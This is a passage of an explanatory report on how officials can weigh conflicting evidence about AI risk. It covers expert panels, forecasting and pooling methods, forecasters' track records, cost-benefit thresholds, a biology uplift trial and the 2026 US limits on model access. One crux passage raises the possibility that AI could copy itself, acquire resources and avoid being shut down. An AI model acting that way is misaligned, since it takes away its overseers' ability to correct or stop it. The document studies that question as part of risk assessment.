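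NeurIPS may not be the right host, however, because it depends heavily on funding from the AI industry and many attendees work in it. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage this much as it handles conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. But a reviewer with a conflict can pass one paper to a colleague, whereas a rule on powerful models could affect the employers of a large share of attendees.

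The UN panel, which was formed after Bommasani wrote, now does part of what he wanted. According to Ressa, its most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. Even so, agreement among 40 people after a few weeks of drafting is much weaker than agreement across a field.

Seeking consensus can also hide minority views. Critics of the IPCC argue that it concentrates on expected outcomes, where its experts can agree on numbers, and plays down extreme ones. In 2007, for example, the IPCC projected that sea levels would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. That range left out the effect of ice flowing faster from Greenland and Antarctica in future, because scientists did not understand the process well enough to estimate it. The report disclosed the omission, but the range was much easier to quote. Bommasani warns that the same could happen with AI, since experts disagree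 most about extreme risks.

Ressa said that 40 people who have to agree "build toward the center", and that the report reflects the panel's minimum level of concern. Requiring agreement could let the most sceptical members keep out alarming claims, which would make Ressa right, but it could also let the most worried members keep out reassuring ones. When such a report doesn't mention a risk, readers can't tell which kind of claim was left out.

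A summary of a panel's views can leave out an important disagreement. Suppose 30 of 40 members put the probability of some disaster at 1%, and the other ten put it at 20%. The panel could truthfully write that "most members consider the risk very low," and the median estimate would be 1%. But the average would be 5.75%, and an official who read only that summary would not learn that a quarter of the panel put the risk 20 times higher than the rest did. The panel could add one sentence giving both estimates and the main reason they differ. Panels can't do this for every finding without making their reports unreadable, but they could do it wherever the minority view, if right, would change a decision.

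The European Union's scientific panel of independent experts avoids some of these difficulties because one of its tasks is much narrower. Under the EU's AI Act, the panel can send the European Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must state the relevant facts and the panel's reasons, and the Commission can then use its legal powers to investigate. The experts need to agree only that there are grounds for suspicion, and they may be able to do so while disagreeing about how capable the model is.

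## Forecasts and structured expert judgement

Forecasters give a probability and a date, so other people can compare their forecasts with what happened. A panel's judgement that an outcome is "plausible" is harder to check, because it can hardly be wrong whether or not the outcome occurs.

### From two conflicting studies to a probability

A forecaster needs a question that somebody can eventually settle, such as "Will a randomised trial with at least 100 professional developers, published in 2027, find a significant time saving from AI?" The forecaster also has to say how the question will be settled if nobody publishes such a trial. The broader question "Does AI make programmers faster?" will never get a final answer.

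The next step is to choose a base rate, which is how often similar claims have turned out to be true. Suppose 4 of 10 comparable office tools saved time when firms tested them. The starting probability for a new AI assistant is then 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. Each study changes the odds by its likelihood ratio, the probability of its result if the assistant saves time divided by the probability of the same result if it doesn't:

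new odds = old odds × ratio for study 1 × ratio for study 2

Suppose two independent trials each have a 60% chance of detecting a real saving and a 20% chance of reporting one that isn't there. The first trial finds a saving, which is 60/20 = 3 times as likely if the saving is real as if it isn't. The second finds none, which is 40/80 = 1/2 as likely if the saving is real. Multiplying the prior odds of 2/3 by both ratios gives new odds of 2/3 × 3 × 1/2 = 1, so the probability that the saving is real is 50%.

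Suppose the trials may share a flaw. Both let developers withhold tasks they don't want to do without AI, as METR's follow-up did, and there is a one-in-four chance that this hides any real saving in both trials. Otherwise each trial detects a real saving 80% of the time, so its overall chance of detecting one is still 60%. Because the first trial found a saving, the flaw can't have hidden it if the saving is real. The second trial should therefore have had an 80% chance of finding it too. Its failure to do so has a ratio of 20/80 = 1/4, which lowers the probability of a real saving to 33%.

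| Results of the two trials | Treated as independent | With the possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One finds a saving, the other doesn't | 50% | 33% |
| Neither finds a saving | 14% | 23% |
| Both find a saving | 86% | 89% |

The second row shows the usual reason for a discount, which is that two null results that may share a cause are weaker evidence than two independent ones. But a standard discount can mislead when studies conflict. In the first row, giving the second trial half weight would raise the probability to 59%, when it should fall. It is safer to ask how likely the second result was, given the first.

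To answer the original question, the forecaster still has to estimate the probability that the 2027 trial finds a saving. If the trial would report a saving 80% of the time when there is one and 5% of the time when there isn't, that probability is 0.33 × 0.8 + 0.67 × 0.05, or about 30%. All these inputs are judgements, but forecasters who disagree can at least see which inputs they dispute.

### Delphi rounds and Cooke's weights

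An official who wants several experts' judgements can use the Delphi method, which keeps the most senior person from dominating. A facilitator sends everyone the same question and evidence, and each expert answers privately and gives reasons. The facilitator then circulates the answers and reasons without names, and the experts revise their estimates. They usually stop after two to four rounds, and the facilitator reports the median of the final estimates. Experts may drift towards the middle without having learned anything, so the facilitator should publish both the first-round and final answers, along with the experts' reasons for changing them.

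Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, which the expert judges to have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of being above the true value. Some of the questions are tests to which the analyst knows the answer and the experts do not. If a well-calibrated expert answers 20 test questions, about one true value should fall below the low figure, nine between the low and middle figures, nine between the middle and high figures, and one above the high figure.

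Suppose expert A's counts are 1, 10, 8 and 1, and expert B's are 4, 6, 6 and 4. B's ranges are too narrow. A statistical test measures how easily chance could explain each expert's departure from the ideal counts, giving A a calibration score of 0.97 and B a score of 0.006. The method multiplies this score by another that rewards narrow ranges. Even if B scores three times as high as A for narrowness, A still receives about 98% of the weight.

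For AI, the difficulty is finding good test questions. Questions about unpublished benchmark results might work for a panel on next year's models, but nobody knows which questions would identify the better judges for a panel on human extinction.

### Pooling and scoring

The method of pooling experts' answers can matter as much as the answers. If three experts give 1%, 5% and 40%, the average is 15% and the median is 5%. Logarithmic pooling gives about 7%. In its simplest form, it multiplies the three odds together and takes the cube root.

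In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) distinguishes between experts who bring independent evidence and experts who interpret the same evidence differently. In his example, two experts put the risk of a catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If they have read the same articles, logarithmic pooling gives about 17%. If their evidence is independent, Bayes' rule gives 4%, because each has separately found reasons for doubt.

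The 4% assumes that both experts started from 50%. If they started from a base rate of 1%, each must have found strong evidence for a catastrophe, and the combined probability would be 81%. Anyone who combines independent experts' estimates this way needs to know their starting points.

The Brier score grades forecasts the same way it grades models' stated confidence, by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if they say 70%, 0.22 if they say 60%, and 0.30 if they say 100%. Forecasters therefore do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because an event with a 2% chance should still happen one time in 50.

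### The expert panel and the biology forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs LEAP, a three-year panel with monthly surveys of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests) and 1,400 members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them, so a lot of uncertainty would remain even if they all agreed.

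In the April–May 2026 survey, panellists again rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who answered both times, the mean rose over nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The gap between the groups roughly halved because the superforecasters' mean rose more.

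The same survey asked when AI would outperform a top-tenth professional at most of the non-physical work in every such occupation, at a limited cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that this had happened. If it did, the median date was 2050. Strictly, this is a forecast of the panel's future opinion. According to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, FRI had already corrected its first LEAP report after a complaint that it had misdescribed a question of this kind.

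In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 skilled forecasters how the risk of a human-caused epidemic would depend on what AI models could do. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the risk of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if a model matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants expected a model to first do this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

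The 0.3% estimate should be an average over futures with and without the capability. If the risk with the capability is 1.5%, the experts can't have given the capability more than a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Group medians need not be exactly consistent, but the early success of o3 should have raised the estimate a good deal.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a later survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median estimate of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the definition was slightly broader and o3's result was months old. The participants were different, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason to doubt that people's answers to hypothetical questions predict what they will think when the event happens.

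The later survey also asked people to predict the result of a trial that tested whether AI helped novices with laboratory work. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. The superforecasters (16%) came closer than the virologists (40%). After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, as if the trial were evidence with a likelihood ratio of about two thirds. A small change is defensible, since the trial tested models from 2025 and the question was about 2028. Their estimates also converged, but they had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial result, so it is unclear which caused this.

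### Bringing worried and unworried people together

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, FRI brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were experts recommended by the project's funder and the effective altruism community, so neither group was a random sample. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

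The main question was the probability that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The gap narrowed by a fifth in percentage points, but argument was not the only cause. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to growing attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for the remaining gap.

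Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds. For example, a worried participant who put the risk at 25% might give a crux a 20% chance of a yes answer, and expect to move to 6.2% if the answer was yes and 29.7% if it was no. These figures are consistent because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would worry more if a group found this, and worried participants would be reassured if none did, but the participants' numbers implied that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

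The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both saw about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that the next thousand years would bring at least one of several severe outcomes, including large falls in population or well-being. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Much of the dispute was therefore about how fast change would come, and the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly.

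Adversarial collaborations often produce only limited convergence. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the researchers who had taken part in one said that beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

The longest record comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by 2025. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%, and domain experts 8.6%. Their Brier scores on this question would be 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1.

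One surprise could be bad luck, but the superforecasters also gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the results on three language-model benchmarks. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts', but they were not independent, because anyone who misjudged how fast language models were improving overall would get all four wrong. The record is therefore strong evidence that these forecasters made one large mistake, but weaker evidence that they are always too cautious about technology. In the same tournament, they were too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

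| Forecast | Forecasters | Forecast value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Superforecasters; experts, 2022 | 2.3%; 8.6% | Happened |
| Best Cybench score in 2025 (cybersecurity) | Median of Epoch AI's survey | 62% | 82% |
| Best FrontierMath score in 2025 | Median of Epoch AI's survey | 40% | 40.7% |
| METR's 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | LEAP experts; superforecasters | 3.4 hours; 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
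| Novices with AI completing laboratory tasks, 2025 | Experts and superforecasters | 27% | 5.2% |

The two rows for 2025 benchmarks come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which found the median forecast about right on two benchmarks, fairly close on two and clearly too low on Cybench. Forecasting one year ahead is easier than forecasting three, so these results do not show that people had learned from the earlier mistake.

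The 2026 results again came faster than expected. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that in the summer top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of these seven famous problems in mathematics. The LEAP experts had estimated a 60% chance of such a result by 2040. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews 18 months of forecasts and finds that superforecasters underestimated progress most and experts somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as advances they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

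Some forecasters overestimated progress. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* predicted very fast progress, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress was about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. Both helped write the scenario, so their assessment is not independent. Naam calculates a far larger gap in real work, with the scenario expecting AI to complete tasks at an 80% success rate that are more than 100 times as long as those measured inside OpenAI and Google.

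Most forecasters have predicted that AI would reach test scores and technical milestones later than it did. The laboratory trial and the company data suggest that forecasters have also expected AI's practical effects too early. An official who moved every AI forecast to an earlier date would correct the first error but make the second one worse.

### AI systems as forecasters

Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares teams of its ten best AI bots and ten professional forecasters on questions about subjects such as company results, elections and geopolitics. In spring 2026, the bots trailed by 1.25 points per question over 99 questions, with a 95% interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. A year earlier, they had trailed by 20 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points for the summer, far too small to distinguish from chance, although individual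 professionals still took the top four places. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of ten, trailing by 12 points.

In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on another set of questions. But FRI last collected the superforecasters' answers in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with those of newer systems. On questions taken from prediction markets, the bots can also see the market's current price. *The copier line* finds that none of 527 ForecastBench entrants demonstrably did better than copying that price.

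Parity makes good forecasts much cheaper for a ministry that could not hire a team of professionals, but it may not hold for the questions in dispute here. Alexander reports that AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress too, and that about a year earlier they did significantly worse on conditional questions. Even a good conditional forecast may not show what effect a policy would have. For example, countries that adopt strict AI rules might have more AI incidents afterwards because the growing danger that led them to adopt the rules also caused the incidents.

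### Whether officials should use probabilities of catastrophe

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a government which restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a forecaster's probability estimate does not provide one. They consider three possible sources for such an estimate. The first is past cases, but nothing similar to human extinction from AI has happened. The second is theory, such as the physics used to estimate the risk of asteroid impacts, but no comparable theory of AI exists. The third is personal judgement, but in the 2022 tournament even the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. They object only to using these estimates in public policy.

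They also argue that a track record cannot show whom to trust about rare events. When an event doesn't happen, the Brier scores for forecasts of 1% and one in a million differ by only 0.0001. In their thought experiment, one forecaster knows every true probability, and another gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. They calculate that telling the two apart reliably by Brier score would take about a trillion forecasts.

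That figure is too high because it assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so chance differences between their questions outweigh the difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, about 80,000 are enough, or about 800 if every event has a true probability below 1%. The practical point still largely holds, because nobody has 800 resolved questions that resemble extinction from AI. FRI's own data also support it, since accuracy on short-term questions in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk.

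Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who think AI is powerful are more likely to study or forecast it. Both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress in capabilities, which gives some reason to doubt this. But someone can underestimate test scores and still overestimate the chance of extinction.

A broader reply is that officials can't avoid judging the risk. A minister who spends nothing on it is treating it as very small, and a stated probability lets others challenge that assumption. Officials may also be able to act without agreeing on the number. One of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". These arguments support using probabilities to expose disagreement, but they don't justify entering 3% into a cost-benefit calculation as though it were an accident rate. *The Doom Franchise*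 (Recht, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the "illusory objectivity" of charts and simulations, citing computer models from the 1970s that predicted environmental collapse.

The objection is much weaker for forecasts of what models will do in the next year or two. Those questions have base rates and trends, and they are resolved often enough to show that the forecasters underestimated how fast models would improve.

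### Belief and plausibility

Lohn proposes asking experts for more than a probability. His example is the chance of rolling a star on a die with three hidden sides and three visible ones, of which one has a star and two are blank. Belief, in his technical sense, is the share of possibilities that the evidence supports, here 1/6. Plausibility is the share that the evidence doesn't rule out, here 4/6, since any of the hidden sides could have a star. The gap between belief and plausibility measures ignorance. Someone who has to give a single probability might say 1/3, the share of visible sides with a star.

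To assess the risk of a catastrophe, an expert would divide 100% among evidence for it (*C*), evidence against it (*N*) and ignorance. Belief is *C*, plausibility is 1 − *N*, and Lohn calculates the probability as *C*/(*C* + *N*). The table uses his illustrative figures for a sceptic and a worried expert.

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
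| Sceptic | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Worried expert | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

The two experts' probabilities differ by a factor of 250, but they have the same belief in a catastrophe. They disagree about the evidence against it and about how much anyone knows. Research on what might prevent a catastrophe could narrow their disagreement, but more research on how one might happen would not address it. The surveys asked only for probabilities, so nobody knows whether real experts resemble the two in this example.

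These measures are no easier to verify than a probability, and converting them into one is also a matter of convention. Another common method splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, which would put the sceptic at about 25% and the worried expert at about 50%. Lohn acknowledges that different rules for combining experts' judgements can give strange and conflicting results. Officials don't need the mathematics to follow his advice to ask, after hearing a probability, how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

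## Deciding while the evidence still conflicts

Lohn's two imaginary experts put the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1% and 25%, but they could still agree on what to do. Both would support a precaution worth taking at a risk of 0.05% and reject one worth taking only above 40%. Their disagreement matters only when the risk needed to justify a precaution falls between their two estimates. Officials therefore need to judge separately how likely the harm is, given the evidence, and how likely it has to be before a particular action is worthwhile. The second judgement depends on what the action costs and how bad the harm would be, so officials can't get it from tests of AI models.

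### When a probability justifies acting

Let *p* be the probability of the harm if nobody acts, *L* the loss if it happens, *e* the share of that loss the action would prevent, and *C* the action's cost. On average the action saves *p* × *L* × *e*, so it is worth taking when that exceeds *C*, or:

*p* > *C*/(*L* × *e*)

For example, if a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent half of a $1 billion loss, the threshold is 10/(1,000 × 0.5), or 2%. If it would prevent only 5% of the loss, the threshold is 20%. A weak safeguard may therefore be a poor choice even when the danger is real, though debates about AI risk tend to focus on *p*.

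The threshold for acting is unrelated to statistical significance. Researchers usually limit the chance of a false positive to 5% to keep false findings out of the literature. An official with a 2% threshold may have good reason to act long before a study meets that standard.

### What a better study is worth

A further study helps with a decision only if some possible result would change it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model substantially helps novices do something dangerous. A trial has a 60% chance of detecting such help if it is real, and a 5% chance of reporting help that isn't there. If the trial finds nothing, the probability falls to:

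(0.10 × 0.40)/(0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 4.5%

With a threshold of 2%, the safeguard is still worthwhile after a null result. A positive result would raise the probability to 57% and lead to the same action, so the trial has no value for this decision. A second independent null result would change the decision by lowering the probability to 1.9%. So would a null result from a single trial with at least an 83% chance of detecting real help.

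If the safeguard costs $30 million, the threshold is 6% and the same trial becomes useful, because a null result would justify dropping the safeguard. The table assumes that costs and losses are spread evenly over five years, that the trial takes one year, and that dropping the safeguard is free.

| Option | Average net benefit, before paying for the trial |
|---|---|
| Introduce the safeguard for five years, without a trial | $20 million |
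| Wait a year for the trial, then decide | $21.5 million |
| Introduce the safeguard now, run the trial, then decide | $25.5 million |

Acting and testing at the same time does best if the trial costs less than $5.5 million and the safeguard can be dropped later. If the safeguard is permanent, the trial can't change anything after the first day, so acting while testing is worth no more than acting without testing, and waiting has a small advantage.

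Irreversible harm has the opposite effect and lowers the threshold for acting before the trial's results. If a later government could repair 80% of the damage, the loss from waiting would be $200 million instead of $1 billion, and the threshold would rise from 6% to 30%. Nobody can undo deaths in an epidemic, so the threshold there stays at 6%. People who want early action tend to stress irreversible harm, and their opponents stress irreversible rules, but the calculation should include both.

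### AI help with biological weapons

Much of the evidence for concern comes from benchmarks such as the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test on which o3 matched a top team of virologists. Officials also have the companies' 2025 statements that they could not rule out their models helping novices.

"Could not rule out" is a weak statement. It fits a probability of 2% as well as one of 60%, and a company could make it simply because its tests were poor. It can justify a precaution, but officials should ask the company for its estimate of the probability.

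The best evidence on the other side is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that represent the steps of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models of the time, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. A risk ratio above 1 means that the group with AI succeeded more often.

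| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (*P* = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (*P* = 0.025) |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | | | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The first row is a null result, with an interval so wide that it is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or raising it more than two and a half times. The other rows suggest a modest benefit. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner. These results deserve less weight than the main one. The researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the result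 for regular attenders is one of several comparisons, any of which could have come out significant by chance.

The trial was also much less sensitive than planned. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish. At the rate they actually saw, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If we again start from a probability of 10%, a null result would lower the probability of a doubling to about 7%, and of a tripling to about 3%. Forecasters who learned the result cut their estimates of epidemic risk by about a third, close to the drop from 10% to 7%. The 7% and 3% figures reflect only that the result wasn't significant. The group with AI did slightly worse on the core tasks, which counts further against a large effect.

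The benchmark and trial results are compatible. Experts wrote the benchmark questions in technical language, while the trial's novices had to know what to ask, notice wrong answers and work with their hands. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use, and 40% of the people with AI access never uploaded a photograph.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Their participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project, so real attempts would be harder. But newer models and more practised users might do better.

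So it is reasonable to conclude that models from mid-2025 probably gave novices some help with parts of the work, but probably did not make them several times more successful. That may be enough to justify a filter that blocks a narrow set of dangerous questions, because such a filter has few drawbacks and the possible loss is enormous. The case for stopping models from answering biology questions in general is much weaker, because that would also deprive students and medical researchers of help. The trial also provides little evidence about the models of December 2026, so an official who uses it to justify removing a safeguard from a current model is relying on a negative finding that is more than a year old.

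### Whether demanding evidence delays regulation

Casper and colleagues argue that a high standard of evidence can be self-defeating, because governments may need rules to get the evidence. Companies know the most about the dangers of their products and have a reason not to record them. The paper quotes legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may later help the other side in court. Unless the law requires records, officials who ask for evidence of a danger may find none, even if staff had noticed it.

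A good safety record can make people overconfident. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after nine successful launches. Nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28% per launch, so they were much weaker evidence of safety than they must have seemed.

Casper and colleagues base their proposed remedy on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because these rules produce evidence. Their 15 goals include registering advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.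 By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully met nine of the goals, and the United Kingdom and the United States one each.

Opponents argue that rules based on speculation can delay useful products, favour large companies that can afford lawyers, and regulate the wrong thing, as thresholds based on training compute did once reasoning models arrived. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep to existing regulation until they understand the marginal risks of AI.

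His side can reply to Casper and colleagues that process rules are more burdensome than they look. The paper calls the downside of requiring some companies to do unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", but it doesn't estimate how large it is. An independent assessment takes skilled people away from other work, and companies that must document dangers may have lawyers write the documents to reveal as little as possible.

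Another objection is that the threshold formula can justify almost anything if the possible loss is large enough. A rule that costs $1 billion and would prevent a tenth of a $10 trillion loss is worthwhile if the loss has a 0.1% chance of occurring. But nobody can reliably distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance for an event without precedent.

Casper and colleagues' best reply on cost is that leading developers have already publicly committed to many of these practices, including risk assessments, so a legal duty adds little to their burden. To those who fear that reports will lead to stricter rules later, they reply that this would happen because the information persuaded people, which is what supporters of evidence-based policy should want. A prediction that a rule will drive companies abroad is also speculative, and should have to meet the same standard as a prediction of harm.

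The objection about tiny probabilities is a good reason to reject an expensive rule that has no other support. It is a weak argument against incident reporting, which would help with ordinary failures as well as catastrophes. The two sides also disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. The 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticise calls for strong evidence before "highly committal" policies, and they largely accept this for substantive rules. The remaining dispute is mostly about which rules are cheap, and researchers could investigate it by measuring what companies spend to comply with existing European Union rules.

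### Choosing among the available actions

The figures in this table are invented, for a possible loss of $100 billion.

| Action | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Worthwhile above | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | $10 million | 1% | 1% | Companies may report little of use |
| Temporary limit | $500 million | 10% | 5% | Officials may extend it without new evidence |
| Permanent rule | $10 billion | 50% | 20% | Hard to correct as models change |

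An official who puts the probability at 3% should adopt only the reporting duty, and one who puts it at 10% could add the temporary limit. A commissioned test doesn't belong in the table because it prevents nothing by itself, but it is worth paying for when its result might move the official's estimate across one of these thresholds.

An if-then rule fixes the response before the evidence arrives. For example, a company might have to add safeguards if novices with its model complete a set of laboratory tasks at twice the rate of novices without it. People who disagree about whether this will ever happen can still agree on the rule, and nobody can change the threshold after seeing the result. But the rule works only if someone can detect that its condition has been met. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, which had fewer than 80 people in each group, about 6.6% of novices succeeded without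 AI. At that rate, a trial would need roughly 250 to 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

### The American limits on access in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the US government restricted several new models because it feared that attackers would use them to find flaws in software. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes what happened in June. President Trump signed an order for a voluntary scheme that let the government examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. A separate directive barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline within days of unveiling them. On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 government-approved customers at the administration's request. The same day, the government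 let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

Fairly weak evidence can justify a limit of a few weeks if the possible loss is a successful attack on critical networks. OpenAI said that Sol did not cross the company's own risk threshold, but it cited uncertainty about unforeseen risks as a reason for releasing the model in phases. The phased release led to lost sales, and it also made network defenders wait for a model that OpenAI described as better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks.

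Critics made two objections. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University, said almost nobody in his industry believed there was "any factual basis" for the action that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. If he was right, even a minor limit on that model was a mistake. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were choosing who got access without a law, a process or oversight. That would be a problem even if the evidence were strong, because companies could not know what they had to show to get a limit lifted.

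The limits let the stronger Mythos 5 come back while Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version, stayed offline. This looks odd but could make sense, because Mythos 5 returned only to a few trusted organisations. A published rule would have let outsiders judge whether the distinction was sensible or arbitrary. It would also have helped in July, when ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) republished a CNBC report that the administration was deciding which companies could use the latest models. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not give approvals for releases.

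Limiting access to AI models can also reduce the evidence about them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that in September the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared new models with partners. Britain's AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch in November, so any hold had either ended by then or didn't cover that model. While it lasted, a hold would have kept out one of the few independent bodies able to show whether the limits were necessary.

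By the end of September, the administration had moved towards process rules. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

AISI later found that GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into its hardest test network. Officials did not have that result in June, so it doesn't show that the June limit was wrong. They could have planned for new evidence by naming a test, a result that would end the limit, and a date when the limit would expire if nobody ran the test.

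### The dispute over perplexity

Companies that want to limit themselves also need a trigger. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's leaders called for AI companies to agree on limits to how capable their models become, with safeguards in place before each further step. OpenAI's chief scientist had already proposed a measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), where he argued for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training.

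The usual form is log-perplexity, also called loss. It is the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would score 0.69, and one that always gave it 60% would score 0.51, so lower is better.

In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the central passage, in which Pachocki says he expects new "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity "and other measurements", until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Perplexity is attractive because it might give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test, and because it takes account of better training methods, which a limit on computing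 power misses.

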